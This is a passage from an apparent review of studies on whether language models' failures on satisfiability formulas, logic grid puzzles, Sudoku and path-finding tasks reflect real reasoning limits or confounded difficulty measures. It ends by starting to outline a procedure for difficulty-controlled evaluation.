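Llama 3.3 had probably seen the standard layout of pigeonhole formulas in textbooks and solver benchmarks. To test whether the model was simply matching that template, Verma gave it satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 18.8% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas with the same number of variables and clauses. The resemblance had some effect, but the model wasn't simply matching a template, because it still called most of the similar formulas satisfiable.

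### How much the results can support

Verma limits the conclusion to these formulas, models and sizes, but the study has other limits. The three models come from two companies and don't reason at length before they answer, so the main test provides little evidence about reasoning models. Mistral gave no usable answer to 29% of the formulas, and Verma counted these as errors. Verma left out a fourth model, gpt-oss-120b, which gave no usable answer to 78%, but including it changes the pooled gap only to 2.5 points. Verma worked alone and can't show that the plans for the accuracy tests came before the results.

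A follow-up measured how many tokens the reasoning model Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote with a limit of about 16,000. The median was 8,385 on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, the reverse of what solver effort would predict. Verma then used larger formulas and doubled the limit. Glucose needed 183 to 11,579 conflicts on the expanders in this set, yet Nemotron's median was 19,976 tokens on expanders and 17,889 on ladders, a difference that could be due to chance. These medians exclude answers that hit the limit, which probably leaves out some of the hardest cases. Even so, the lengths of the model's answers should have differed far more if it had been searching the way a solver does.

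The random unsatisfiable formulas took the most text. In the first test, Nemotron reached the limit on all 28 that it attempted, although Glucose needs only about 11 conflicts for one with 24 variables. Length may be one reason, since such a formula has 144 clauses, while an expander with as many variables has 64. A solver looks up the relevant clauses almost instantly, but a model that works in writing has to go back over them, and the conflict count doesn't include that work.

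### Pairs that differ by one edit

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, addressed the preference for one answer by testing models on pairs of similar formulas. They generated unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable, then made each one satisfiable by negating one literal, replacing one variable or deleting one clause. They made 70 pairs at each size and gave a model credit for a pair only if it classified both formulas correctly.

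This score is much harder to raise by guessing. A model that always answers "satisfiable" has 50% accuracy but gets no pairs right. A model that ignores the formula and answers "satisfiable" with probability q gets a pair right with probability q × (1 − q), which is at most 25%.

The edit also leaves the satisfiable formula with fewer solutions than usual. Any assignment that satisfies it must make the original clause false, because the original formula was unsatisfiable. All the solutions therefore lie within one eighth of the assignments, so a model can't easily find one by chance.

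Before using pairs, Zhang and colleagues had tested 12 models on random formulas with 75 variables. Most models called nearly every formula satisfiable, so they scored close to 100% at 3.5 clauses per variable and close to 0% at 5 or more. On the pairs, the ordinary models got nearly all right at the smallest sizes but typically fewer than 20% at 25 variables or more, even though their accuracy on individual formulas was still near 50%. GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but about four in five of its runs at 50 variables timed out, so the lower score reflects the time limit more than the model's ability.

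Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models don't solve SAT reliably at scale. That fairly describes the models they tested, the strongest of which came out in 2025. The conclusion doesn't explain why accuracy fell, because going from 25 to 50 variables also doubles the number of clauses and raises the search effort. The paired formulas match in length and appearance but require different work, since one has a solution to find and the other requires ruling out every assignment.

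Their 2-SAT results are the best evidence in this group that the amount of computation matters. At 50 variables, GPT-5 still got nearly all 2-SAT pairs right but mostly timed out on 3-SAT. Unlike 3-SAT, 2-SAT has a fast method that needs no search. Its clauses are also shorter, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of search.

Zhang and colleagues also translated the formulas into questions about graphs, where the model had to find a small set of points that touches every line. GPT-5's share of correct pairs at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%. The translation preserves the answer but makes the instance much bigger. The standard method turns 25 variables and about 90 clauses into a graph with more than 300 points, so the drop doesn't show that the model depends on familiar wording.

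### Solver effort as a control

None of the three studies tested accuracy on checked answers while changing solver effort by a factor of ten or more and keeping everything else the same. Hazra and colleagues varied the number of clauses, which changes solver effort, the chance of guessing correctly and the most likely answer at once. Zhang and colleagues controlled for guessing but did not measure solver effort for each pair. Verma controlled for density and varied solver effort, but only by a factor of about 3.5 at the sizes where the models could still answer.

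That test is now easier to run. The ratio between Verma's expanders and ladders passes ten at about 36 variables. The models in the main test were too weak for formulas of that size, but GPT-5 already solved most 25-variable pairs, and newer models are stronger. Each formula would need a satisfiable counterpart, and a model that answers "satisfiable" would have to give an assignment.

The choice of solver would still matter, because the expander formulas are hard only for programs that work by resolution. A program that treats each rule as an equation about odd and even numbers, and adds up the equations, solves the expanders as easily as the ladders. A model that noticed the parity would show no gap between them, and that would be a sign of good reasoning. Verma's models clearly hadn't noticed it, since they got many of both kinds wrong.

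*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to justify their answers with formal proofs and found that they struggled with Tseitin formulas, which it attributes to the hidden parity rule. On another problem, o3 returned an empty proof and wrote that the task was too complex. A model can correctly answer "unsatisfiable" in one word, but it has to write out every step of a proof, so solver effort could matter more in tests that require proofs.

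*Beyond Clause Count* (Jiang and Cai, 2026) supports some connection between difficulty for solvers and difficulty for models. Jiang and Cai found that Tseitin formulas with the same number of clauses could differ a lot in difficulty for models if they were built on different networks. However, Verma points out that the number of variables, the length of the text and the width of the clauses also varied between their groups.

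Solver effort is therefore more useful as a control than as a predictor of how well a model will do. Even when two sets of formulas have equal conflict counts, they can differ in length, how familiar they look and how easy they are to guess. For Llama 3.3, the familiar layout mattered more than the number of conflicts.

It may be better to control the size of the contradiction directly. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) generate 2-SAT formulas and can set the size of the contradictory part separately from surface features such as length, wording and clause order. The same property tracked search effort in Mammen and Hogg's unsolvable problems. In 2-SAT, the contradiction is a chain of implications that leads from a variable to its opposite and back, so a researcher knows which steps a model has to find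 and can count them without running a solver.

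## Logic grid puzzles and Sudoku: candidate answers and backtracking

Logic grid puzzles are closely related to satisfiability problems but are written in ordinary English. The solver has to work out details such as who lives in which house and what each person drinks, from clues that together allow only one answer. A model can fail by misreading a clue or by searching badly, and a wrong answer looks the same either way.

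### A puzzle with three houses

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, give an example with three houses in a row. Eric, Peter and Arnold each live in one of them. One drinks milk, one water and one tea, and their hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
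5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in house 2.

The milk drinker can't be in house 1 because clue 4 places someone to their left. Clue 6 excludes house 2, so Eric, who drinks milk, lives in house 3 and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold isn't in house 1, so he lives in house 2 and drinks water. Peter therefore lives in house 1 and drinks tea. Eric must be the photographer and Peter the gardener, which the solver can work out without guessing at any step.

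### Candidate answers and conflicts

Lin and colleagues measure difficulty in two ways. The first is the number of candidate answers, meaning all the ways to fill in the grid before using any clues. With N houses, each attribute (such as drinks) can be arranged in N! ways, so M attributes give (N!)^M candidates. The example has three houses and three attributes, so it has (3!)^3 = 216 candidates.

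The second measure is the average number of conflicts the solver Z3 encounters over 32 runs. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by deduction alone, one step at a time, like the example.

A puzzle can have a huge number of candidates and still need no backtracking. Six houses with six attributes allow (6!)^6, or about 1.4 × 10^17, candidates. Suppose five clues each put a person in a numbered house, and 25 more each match one of those people with a drink, a pet or some other value. Every clue fills in one cell, and elimination fills in the other six, so the solver never has to guess.

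### The ZebraLogic results

Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles, 40 for each size from 2 houses and 2 attributes (2×2) to 6×6. Their program started from a finished grid, listed true clues about it, and removed clues as long as the puzzle still had only one solution. Models saw one solved example and had to write their reasoning before the answer. An answer counted only if every cell was right, so guessing helps very little outside the smallest sizes.

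The table shows accuracy for five of the models. *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the average number of conflicts for each group.

| Group | Candidates | Average conflicts | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | under 10^3 | 0.3 | 39.4% | 81.3% | 84.7% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
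| Medium | 10^3 to 10^6 | 8.0 | 0.7% | 22.5% | 28.9% | 95.7% | 92.1% |
| Large | 10^6 to 10^10 | 27.1 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 73.5% | 78.0% |
| X-Large | over 10^10 | 83.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 28.5% | 42.5% |

Most models struggled once a puzzle had more than about 10 million candidates or 20 conflicts. Lin and colleagues call this the "curse of complexity". They argue that it persists with larger models and more computation when answering, which suggests inherent constraints on how language models reason.

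The results support the claim about model size. Llama 3.1 405B has about 50 times as many parameters as the 8B version and did much better on Small and Medium puzzles, but it solved almost none of the larger ones. The results support the claim about computation less strongly. When GPT-4o gave 128 answers to each puzzle, at least one was right for 69.1% of all puzzles but only 7.0% of X-Large ones. Writing longer reasoning helped far more. o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, roughly ten times the length of GPT-4o's visible reasoning, and solved 17.0% of X-Large puzzles. The full o1 solved 42.5%.

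Lin and colleagues also found that o1-preview wrote about 400 hidden tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, and that its hidden token count leveled off above 30 conflicts. At that rate, 30 conflicts would take about 12,000 tokens and an average X-Large puzzle about 33,000. So o1-preview may have failed on many X-Large puzzles because it stopped too early. But puzzles with more conflicts usually have more clues to read and more cells to fill in, so not all of those tokens went into search.

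### Newer models on harder puzzles

As of June 2026, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting had the best score on the official ZebraLogic leaderboard, 91.7%, compared with 81.0% for o1. Jeon and colleagues built a harder set of 500 puzzles, ZebraLogic-Hard, with the same four groups. Its X-Large puzzles have only slightly more candidates than the original X-Large puzzles but about twice as many conflicts.

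| Group | Average conflicts | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6.0 | 60.8% | 76.8% | 88.8% |
| Medium | 19.8 | 27.2% | 84.8% | 74.4% |
| Large | 50.2 | 9.6% | 72.8% | 46.4% |
| X-Large | 161.4 | 0.0% | 58.4% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking solved more than half of the X-Large puzzles, so the threshold of 20 conflicts applied to the models of early 2025, not to language models in general. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning still collapsed, much as GPT-4o's had. The two tests used different prompts and different kinds of clues, so their scores are not directly comparable.

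### What makes Sudoku hard for people

Sudoku puzzles have the same structure as logic grids but almost no text. The solver fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 block contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, compared ways of predicting how long people take to solve a puzzle. The data covered more than 1,700 puzzles from two websites, with an average of at least 100 solvers per puzzle.

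Pelánek modeled a person who uses two simple rules. The first fills a cell when only one digit can go there, and the second places a digit when only one cell in a row, column or block can take it. When neither rule works, the model picks a cell and counts the simple steps needed to show that each wrong digit leads to a contradiction. Pelánek calls this count the refutation score, and it resembles search depth.

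The model also counts how many cells a solver could fill in next. If there are ten such cells, a person soon finds one, but if there are only two, the person may search for a long time. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with people's average solving times.

| Measure | fed-sudoku.eu | sudoku.org.uk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps taken by a backtracking program | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Number of digits given at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 |
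| Number of cells ready to fill in early on | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Total refutation score | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Four measures combined | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The number of empty cells is 81 minus the number of given digits, so the two predict solving time equally poorly. The kind of deduction a puzzle requires and the order in which deductions become available are much better predictors. Even among puzzles that the two simple rules can solve, some took people more than twice as long as others.

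The backtracking program was the worst predictor in the table, so we should be cautious about using a solver's work to rate difficulty. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Williams, 2026) gives another reason by comparing two puzzles, each with 17 given digits, that can both be solved with the two simple rules. To prove that each had only one solution, the same solver needed no iterations of its main calculation for one and 16,367 for the other. When Williams turned off the step that simplifies a puzzle in advance, the counts were 16,681 and 26,353. The 32 runs in ZebraLogic average out Z3's random choices, but not the effect of how the researchers encoded the puzzle.

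### Networks that slow down on harder puzzles

Some recent studies measure how long small neural networks spend on Sudoku and mazes. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied looped models, which pass an internal state through the same layers repeatedly until it settles on an answer. They started each model from many slightly different states and found that, on hard puzzles, a tiny change in the starting state could increase the number of loops by orders of magnitude.

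The slow runs got stuck near answers that were almost right, which were dead ends in mazes and grids with repeated digits in Sudoku. Lai and colleagues also trained a small model on systems of equations. The instability came only from variables that required several steps of elimination, not from those the model could find by direct substitution. That resembles Pelánek's distinction between simple rules and longer refutations.

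Lai and colleagues conclude that hard problems inevitably cause such slowdowns. But they judge difficulty mainly by the number of loops a model needs, so their results describe what happens during a slow run better than they predict which puzzles will cause one. They also tested small specialized networks, so a chat model that writes out its reasoning may behave differently.

Independent measures of difficulty predict these slowdowns moderately at best. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between puzzle difficulty and the time a special-purpose network takes on Sudoku. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) tested two looped models on 42,023 hard Sudoku puzzles. The number of times a solver backtracked predicted the models' time to finish hardly better than the number of empty cells did. The correlations were 0.365 for backtracks and 0.356 for empty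 cells in one model, and 0.202 and 0.201 in the other.

Human solving times may be a useful guide to difficulty for chat models within a single type of puzzle. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared people's response times with the number of reasoning tokens that models used. Within a type, puzzles that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too. This pattern did not hold across types, as arithmetic puzzles were the hardest for people and the easiest for every model. Pelánek's measures are therefore worth testing on language models, but only for comparing one Sudoku with another.

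### Which measure predicts failure better

The number of candidate answers depends only on the size of the grid, so it is the same for all 40 ZebraLogic puzzles of a given size and can't explain why a model solves some and not others. Conflicts can differ between puzzles of the same size, which makes them the better measure in principle. But the two measures are confounded across the four ZebraLogic groups because both rise with the number of cells.

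Jeon and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B, a language model that can fill in the cells of its answer in any order, on 30,000 puzzles like those in ZebraLogic-Hard. It solved 50.0% of the original X-Large puzzles and 51.2% of the X-Large puzzles in the harder set, even though the number of conflicts doubled. Conflicts may still matter, because the model had trained on puzzles from the same generator as the harder set.

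A second model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, was trained on the same puzzles but had to write its answer from left to right with no intermediate steps. It solved 0.8% of the X-Large puzzles in the harder set. The test puzzles had the same candidates and conflicts for both models, so these measures would not predict the 50-point gap between them.

Jeon and colleagues also tested these models on 7×7 staff rosters, in which each person works each of seven shifts once and each shift has one person per day. With a search that kept ten partial answers at a time, LLaMA solved 35.0% of the rosters that a conventional solver completed without backtracking. It solved 21.2% of those that took the solver 5 to 19 backtracks, 23.8% with 20 to 49 and 25.0% with 50 to 149. Whether a roster needed any backtracking seems to have mattered more than how much, although each group had only 80 rosters.

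ZebraLogic already contains the puzzles for a better test. Its 2×6, 3×4, 4×3 and 6×2 grids all have 12 cells but have 64, 1,296, 13,824 and 518,400 candidate answers, respectively. Comparing accuracy across these four sizes would hold the length of the answer roughly constant, and comparing puzzles of the same size would show whether conflicts affect accuracy. Benchmarks still tend to set difficulty by size. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets four levels for each of 21 puzzle types by varying grid size and clue density, with only five puzzles at each level.

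### Separating search from reading

Neither the number of candidates nor the number of conflicts measures the work of understanding the clues. In *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) separated this work from the search by having a model translate each clue into a formal constraint and a solver find the answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-Instruct on the original ZebraLogic puzzles.

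| Group | Model solves the puzzle | Model translates, solver searches |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 99.4% | 95.9% |
| Medium | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Large | 55.0% | 91.5% |
| X-Large | 6.5% | 85.5% |

The model could translate most X-Large puzzles correctly, so misread clues explain only a small part of its failures on them. Some of the remaining failures may not have been failures of search, because the model could write at most 4,096 tokens and longer solutions may not have fit. The same limit probably explains why another model, gpt-oss-20b, translated only 8.0% of X-Large puzzles correctly but 86.3% of those in the next larger group, where the limit was 30,720 tokens.

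Translation also gets harder as puzzles grow. Skaisgiris and colleagues made 400 larger puzzles, ranging from 7×5 to 8×10, the last of which has about 10^46 candidates. Even with the higher token limit, Qwen's translations led to the right answer for only 43.8% of the 400 puzzles. The solver did all the searching, so most of these failures probably came from translation errors. Lower accuracy on larger puzzles can therefore come from having more clues to read as well as more searching to do.

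Misreading may also explain why GPT-5.4 Thinking failed on 23% of the Small puzzles in ZebraLogic-Hard, which have fewer than 1,000 candidates. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a far weaker model, solved slightly more of them (80.8%) after training on similar puzzles. That training may have taught it what the generator means by words such as "between", which could mean directly between two houses or anywhere between them. If GPT-5.4 Thinking translated the clues for a solver, researchers could see which ones it misread.

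## How often difficulty was confounded, and in which direction

Eight of the best-known claims that language models cannot reason, plan or calculate come from the puzzles, arithmetic and logic problems described so far. Two more recent claims help show whether researchers have controlled difficulty better since the Apple study.

These ten claims are prominent, not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate how often difficulty is confounded in general. Flawed tests are probably overrepresented among them, because papers with a disputed test attract more replies than papers with a sound one.

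### Nine puzzles with hand-set levels

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including satisfiability, Sudoku, River Crossing and Rubik's Cube. Each kind had up to six levels of difficulty, and a program checked every answer. Scores were high at level 1 and fell most between levels 3 and 4. The team calls this "reasoning collapse" and concludes that the models rely on brittle heuristics that don't scale.

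The team describes the levels as comparable across puzzles, but it did not run a solver to measure search effort. It describes level 5 as "beyond typical LRM capacity", so a collapse at that level is nearly true by definition. It also places the collapse threshold where accuracy falls fastest, and any falling curve has such a point, even if it falls gently.

The token budget did not grow with the puzzles, and the team counted unfinished answers as collapses, so a model that ran out of tokens was scored the same as one that lost track. The team reports neither how many instances each level had nor whether a program confirmed that they had solutions. This matters most for the Water Jug puzzle, which asks for an exact amount of water using two jugs. Every model failed at level 5, and the team gives the arithmetic condition for a solution to exist but doesn't say whether the instances at that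 level met it.

The strongest models did better than the conclusion suggests. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and solved the satisfiability formulas at every level up to the sixth. Gemini 3 Pro passed more than 70%.

### Finding a path through a list of connections

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) controlled difficulty much more tightly in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. They gave models a list of one-way connections between numbered points and asked for a path from one point to another. A path always existed, and a simple program can find it in time proportional to the size of the problem.

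The experiment separately varied the number of connections leaving the starting point, from 2 to 16, and the lookahead, from 2 to 800. Lookahead is the search depth needed to choose the right first move. Each combination had ten instances.

Every model's accuracy fell abruptly to about zero as the lookahead grew, and it fell at shorter lookaheads when there were more first moves to choose from. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini held up longer than ordinary models, with accuracy dropping at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, the larger model o3 solved 10% of instances with two first moves and none with more. The reasoning models rarely reached their token limits, so the limits did not cause the drop.

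Rameshkumar and colleagues then removed the need to search by giving the models a single chain of up to 1,536 points, much like the corridor with one legal move at each step. Accuracy was higher but still fell quickly on long chains. But when they listed the connections in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect.

They take this as further evidence that reasoning ability is the limit. A narrower reading fits better, because the shuffled and ordered lists require the same answer and neither requires any search. Shuffling only makes the next connection harder to find among hundreds of others. A model that found the right one 99.9% of the time would still complete a 1,536-step chain only about 22% of the time.

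R1's written reasoning on branching graphs suggests the same conclusion. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 answers in which R1 wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 of them, R1 had overlooked a listed connection, and in 5 it had missed one of the exits from the starting point.

Another version of the experiment turned the same graphs into "if A, then B" sentences with made-up words and asked only for the next step of a proof. Accuracy began to collapse earlier, at lookaheads between 10 and 64, and settled near random guessing. The answer was a single step, so its length can't explain the collapse, but the amount of text the model had to read might. If every branch is as long as the lookahead, a lookahead of 64 means about 128 sentences with two branches and about 1,000 with sixteen.

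### Ten claims compared

The table lists the ten claims. The first column gives the section that describes each of the first eight, the middle columns describe the original study, and the last column reports what later tests or a better control showed.

| Section and study | Ability said to be missing | Difficulty measure | Solvability checked | Search effort and output length measured | Solver or human baseline | Later result |
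|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping: Shojaee and colleagues | Reasoning beyond a certain complexity | Number of disks or checkers | Not needed, every size has a solution | Tokens only | None | GPT-4.1 mini finished 20 disks, one move per call |
| River Crossing: Shojaee and colleagues | The same | Number of pairs | No, in the first version | Tokens only | None | Six or more pairs had no solution; Gemini 2.5 Pro solved three |
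| Blocks World: Valmeekam and colleagues | Planning | Number of blocks | Every instance has a plan | Plan length only | Planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best of three planners |
| Multiplication: Dziri and colleagues | Carrying out a procedure step by step | Digits, and depth and width of the calculation | Not needed | Number of steps; no search involved | None | A two-layer network learned 4-digit multiplication with different training |
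| The same problem in different words: McCoy and colleagues | Handling rare tasks as well as common ones | Matched by design | Not needed | Answer length matched; no search involved | None | o1-preview closed most of the gap between common and rare tasks |
| The same problem in different words: Mirzadeh and colleagues | Genuine logical reasoning | Number of clauses | Not needed | Neither | None | Larger numbers and ambiguous wording explained much of the drop |
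| Satisfiability: Hazra and colleagues (2024) | True reasoning | Clauses per variable | Yes | Not for each formula | Solver | DeepSeek-R1 did well even in the hard region |
| Logic grid puzzles: Lin and colleagues | Reasoning that scales with complexity | Candidate answers and conflicts | Yes | Both | Solver | o3-mini scored 91.7% overall |
| *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* | Tracking states and constraints on large puzzles | Levels set by hand | Not reported | Tokens only | None | GPT-5 Pro already passed about 80% |
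| Rameshkumar and colleagues | Generalizing to deeper problems | Lookahead and number of branches | Yes | Search depth and tokens | None | All models nearly perfect on chains listed in order |

In eight of the ten studies, the measure of difficulty rose with something else that could lower accuracy, such as the length of the answer, the amount of text to read or the size of the numbers. The exceptions are the cipher tests, which held the amount of work constant by design, and the Blocks World tests, whose instances were too small for their size to explain the failures. Seven of the ten studies compared the models with neither a solver nor people. Only Lin and colleagues measured a solver's effort on each puzzle.

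The confound mostly made models look worse than they were. The two newest studies suggest that controls for difficulty have improved unevenly. Rameshkumar and colleagues checked solvability, token limits and search depth, while the nine-puzzle study, published several months later, set its difficulty levels by judgment.

### What happened to the claims

Two of the ten claims failed at least partly once researchers controlled for difficulty. The River Crossing results for six or more pairs were invalid because those puzzles had no solution. The claim from *GSM-Symbolic* lost most of its support for the stronger models when a later test filtered out the ambiguous statements. GPT-4o took both tests, so newer models can't explain the change. Some smaller models still did worse on new versions of familiar questions.

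Four claims survived in a narrower form, as weaknesses that could matter in practice but are not an inability to reason. Models make mistakes when they write out a long Tower of Hanoi solution in one answer. Small networks fail to learn long multiplication from questions and answers alone. On ciphers, even o1-preview did better when the answer was a likely sentence. Models that handle long ordered lists fail on shuffled ones.

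Better models alone overturned three claims, which concerned small Blocks World tasks, satisfiability problems and large logic grids. Earlier models really were poor at these tasks, and the mistake was to generalize from one generation of models to all language models. A better measure of difficulty would have made the results more precise but would not have reversed them.

This leaves the nine-puzzle study, which nobody has repeated with difficulty controlled. The results from its strongest models already contradict a general claim of collapse, but the study can't show why the weaker models failed.

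Newer successes are sometimes weak evidence against an older claim. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus describes his whiplash at seeing the Apple critique followed by gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, in May 2026, by an OpenAI model's solution to a famous open problem. Those results make it hard to maintain that models can't reason at all, but they are little evidence of whether a model can write out 255 moves without a slip, which is a different ability. The evidence against the Blocks World claim is more direct, because newer models solved new instances of the same kind of task.

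### When easy tests made models look better

A confound can also make a model look more capable than it is. NLGraph, a benchmark of questions about networks, rates difficulty by the number of points in the network and puts the largest problems in its "hard" group. On those problems, o3-mini found a full path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%, which looks like mastery of search.

Rameshkumar and colleagues showed that the hard problems need almost no search. The benchmark connects points at random, and in such a network with N points and connection probability p, the average distance between two points is about

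(ln N − 0.577) / ln(pN) + 1/2.

NLGraph's hard problems have at least 26 points and a connection probability of at least 0.3, so the formula for average distance gives at most 1.8 steps. The lookahead can't be greater than the distance, so a model rarely has to look more than two steps ahead. For 100 points, the formula gives 1.7. By this measure, the benchmark's larger problems need slightly less search than its smaller ones, although they contain more text.

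Rubik's Cube may be a similar case in the nine-puzzle study. According to the team's summary of the tasks, the prompt gives the model the turns that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by listing those turns in reverse order, each in the opposite direction. This requires no search and no representation of the cube, and the answer is only as long as the scramble. The team describes the puzzle as a search through a vast space, and the cube does have about 4.3 × 10^19 reachable positions, but all six models solved levels 1 to 3, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6.

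The study's program for verifying Checker Jumping solutions is also too lenient. The rules allow a checker to jump only over one of the other color, but the program tests only whether the cell in between is occupied. It would accept a solution in which a red checker jumps over another red one.

Satisfiability formulas with few clauses, River Crossing with a four-seat boat and Blocks World instances without deadlocks flattered models in the same way.

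Exams written for people can have the same effect. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, point out that the AIME mathematics competition forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on the AIME would not predict how a model does on the same kind of problem with larger numbers.

### What systematic reviews can say about the rate

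Bean and colleagues come closest to measuring how common weak tests are. They studied a large sample of benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those for relevance, leaving 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. About 82 of the 445 (18.5%) were about reasoning.

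| Feature of the benchmark or its article | Share of 445 |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to | 53.4% |
| Comparison with other benchmarks of the same ability | 35.2% |
| Comparison with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| A structured answer format, such as JSON, for at least some questions | 21.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Producing the required answer format can be a task in itself. A model that solves the problem but breaks the format scores zero, the same as a model that fails to solve it. Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every article they reviewed.

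The review's figures exclude benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its automatic screening may have dropped some relevant articles. One reviewer made the main judgments for most articles. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the percentages could change with different reviewers.

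The review also covered more than confounded difficulty. Bean and colleagues recommend controlling for unrelated demands, but they don't report how many benchmarks did so, how many checked solvability, or how many measured search effort. Whether a benchmark has a human baseline doesn't establish whether it confounds difficulty. Judging the 82 or so reasoning benchmarks by the same columns as the ten claims would give an actual rate of confounding, at least for work published at those conferences.

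### Failures on easy questions

Difficulty can't explain every failure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026), from a team at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, posed in text and images. In one, the model sees a row of coffee mugs and has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

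*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exam has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to get all four questions in a family right. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

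Scattered mistakes would produce most of that drop. If four answers are independent and each has a 97% chance of being right, all four will be right about 89% of the time. If a model instead always failed on the same few families, its score for whole families would stay close to 97%. The top five models also got at least one answer right in every family. They seem to make occasional mistakes on many kinds of question rather than lack a particular skill.

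The exam shows that such slips persist, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because it left out questions that every model already answered reliably. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to a person.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. Many of the errors may therefore come from misreading the picture, which is still a failure on an easy task but gives little evidence about reasoning.

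Irrelevant text can also lower a model's accuracy. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam, with an irrelevant passage added to some of the questions. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode, although the estimates leave room for modest differences. The passage gave the models more to read but did not change the economics, so a harder calculation can't explain the loss. The most affected models were not simply the least accurate ones. By contrast, irrelevant statements barely affected GPT-4o on school mathematics once the ambiguous ones were removed. The difference may come from the kind of passage or the kind of question.

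Reasoning models can do worse than ordinary ones on very short problems. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) compares them on simple patterns of inference. Both kinds of model did well when formal logic and everyday judgment agreed about whether a conclusion follows. When logic and everyday judgment disagreed, reasoning models often matched everyday judgment less well than ordinary models that wrote out their steps, even when both models came from the same base model.

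Ross's paradox, named after the philosopher Alf Ross, is one of the hardest patterns for all the models. Standard formal systems allow the inference from "you ought to post the letter" to "you ought to post the letter or burn it", which most people reject. The inference takes one step, so neither search nor length can explain the difficulty. A model that accepts it may be correctly following formal rules where a person would expect ordinary conversation, in which case whether the answer counts as a failure depends on the standard the test applies.

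## A procedure for difficulty-controlled evaluation

Separate studies already use most of the steps below, though none of the ten studies just compared used all of them. Planning researchers have the most practice with these steps. Since 1998 they have held the International Planning Competition, whose organizers run every program on new problems, with the same hardware and the same time and memory limits. In *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025) urged people who test language models to adopt these habits. The conference version, *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026), describes more than fifteen common pitfalls and recommends an action for most of them. Katz and colleagues mainly address people who build planners, so the procedure here adds measurements of each instance and a way to analyze them.

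### Step 1: state the claim

The claim that a model "cannot plan" is too broad to test. A testable claim specifies the task, the feature that causes the failure, and what the model can do without that feature. For example, a researcher might claim that a model can find its way through a maze but fails when switches open and close the doors, even if the switches don't make the route longer or harder to search for.

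The researcher also has to say whether any solution counts or only a shortest one, because finding a shortest one can be much harder, as it is in Blocks World.

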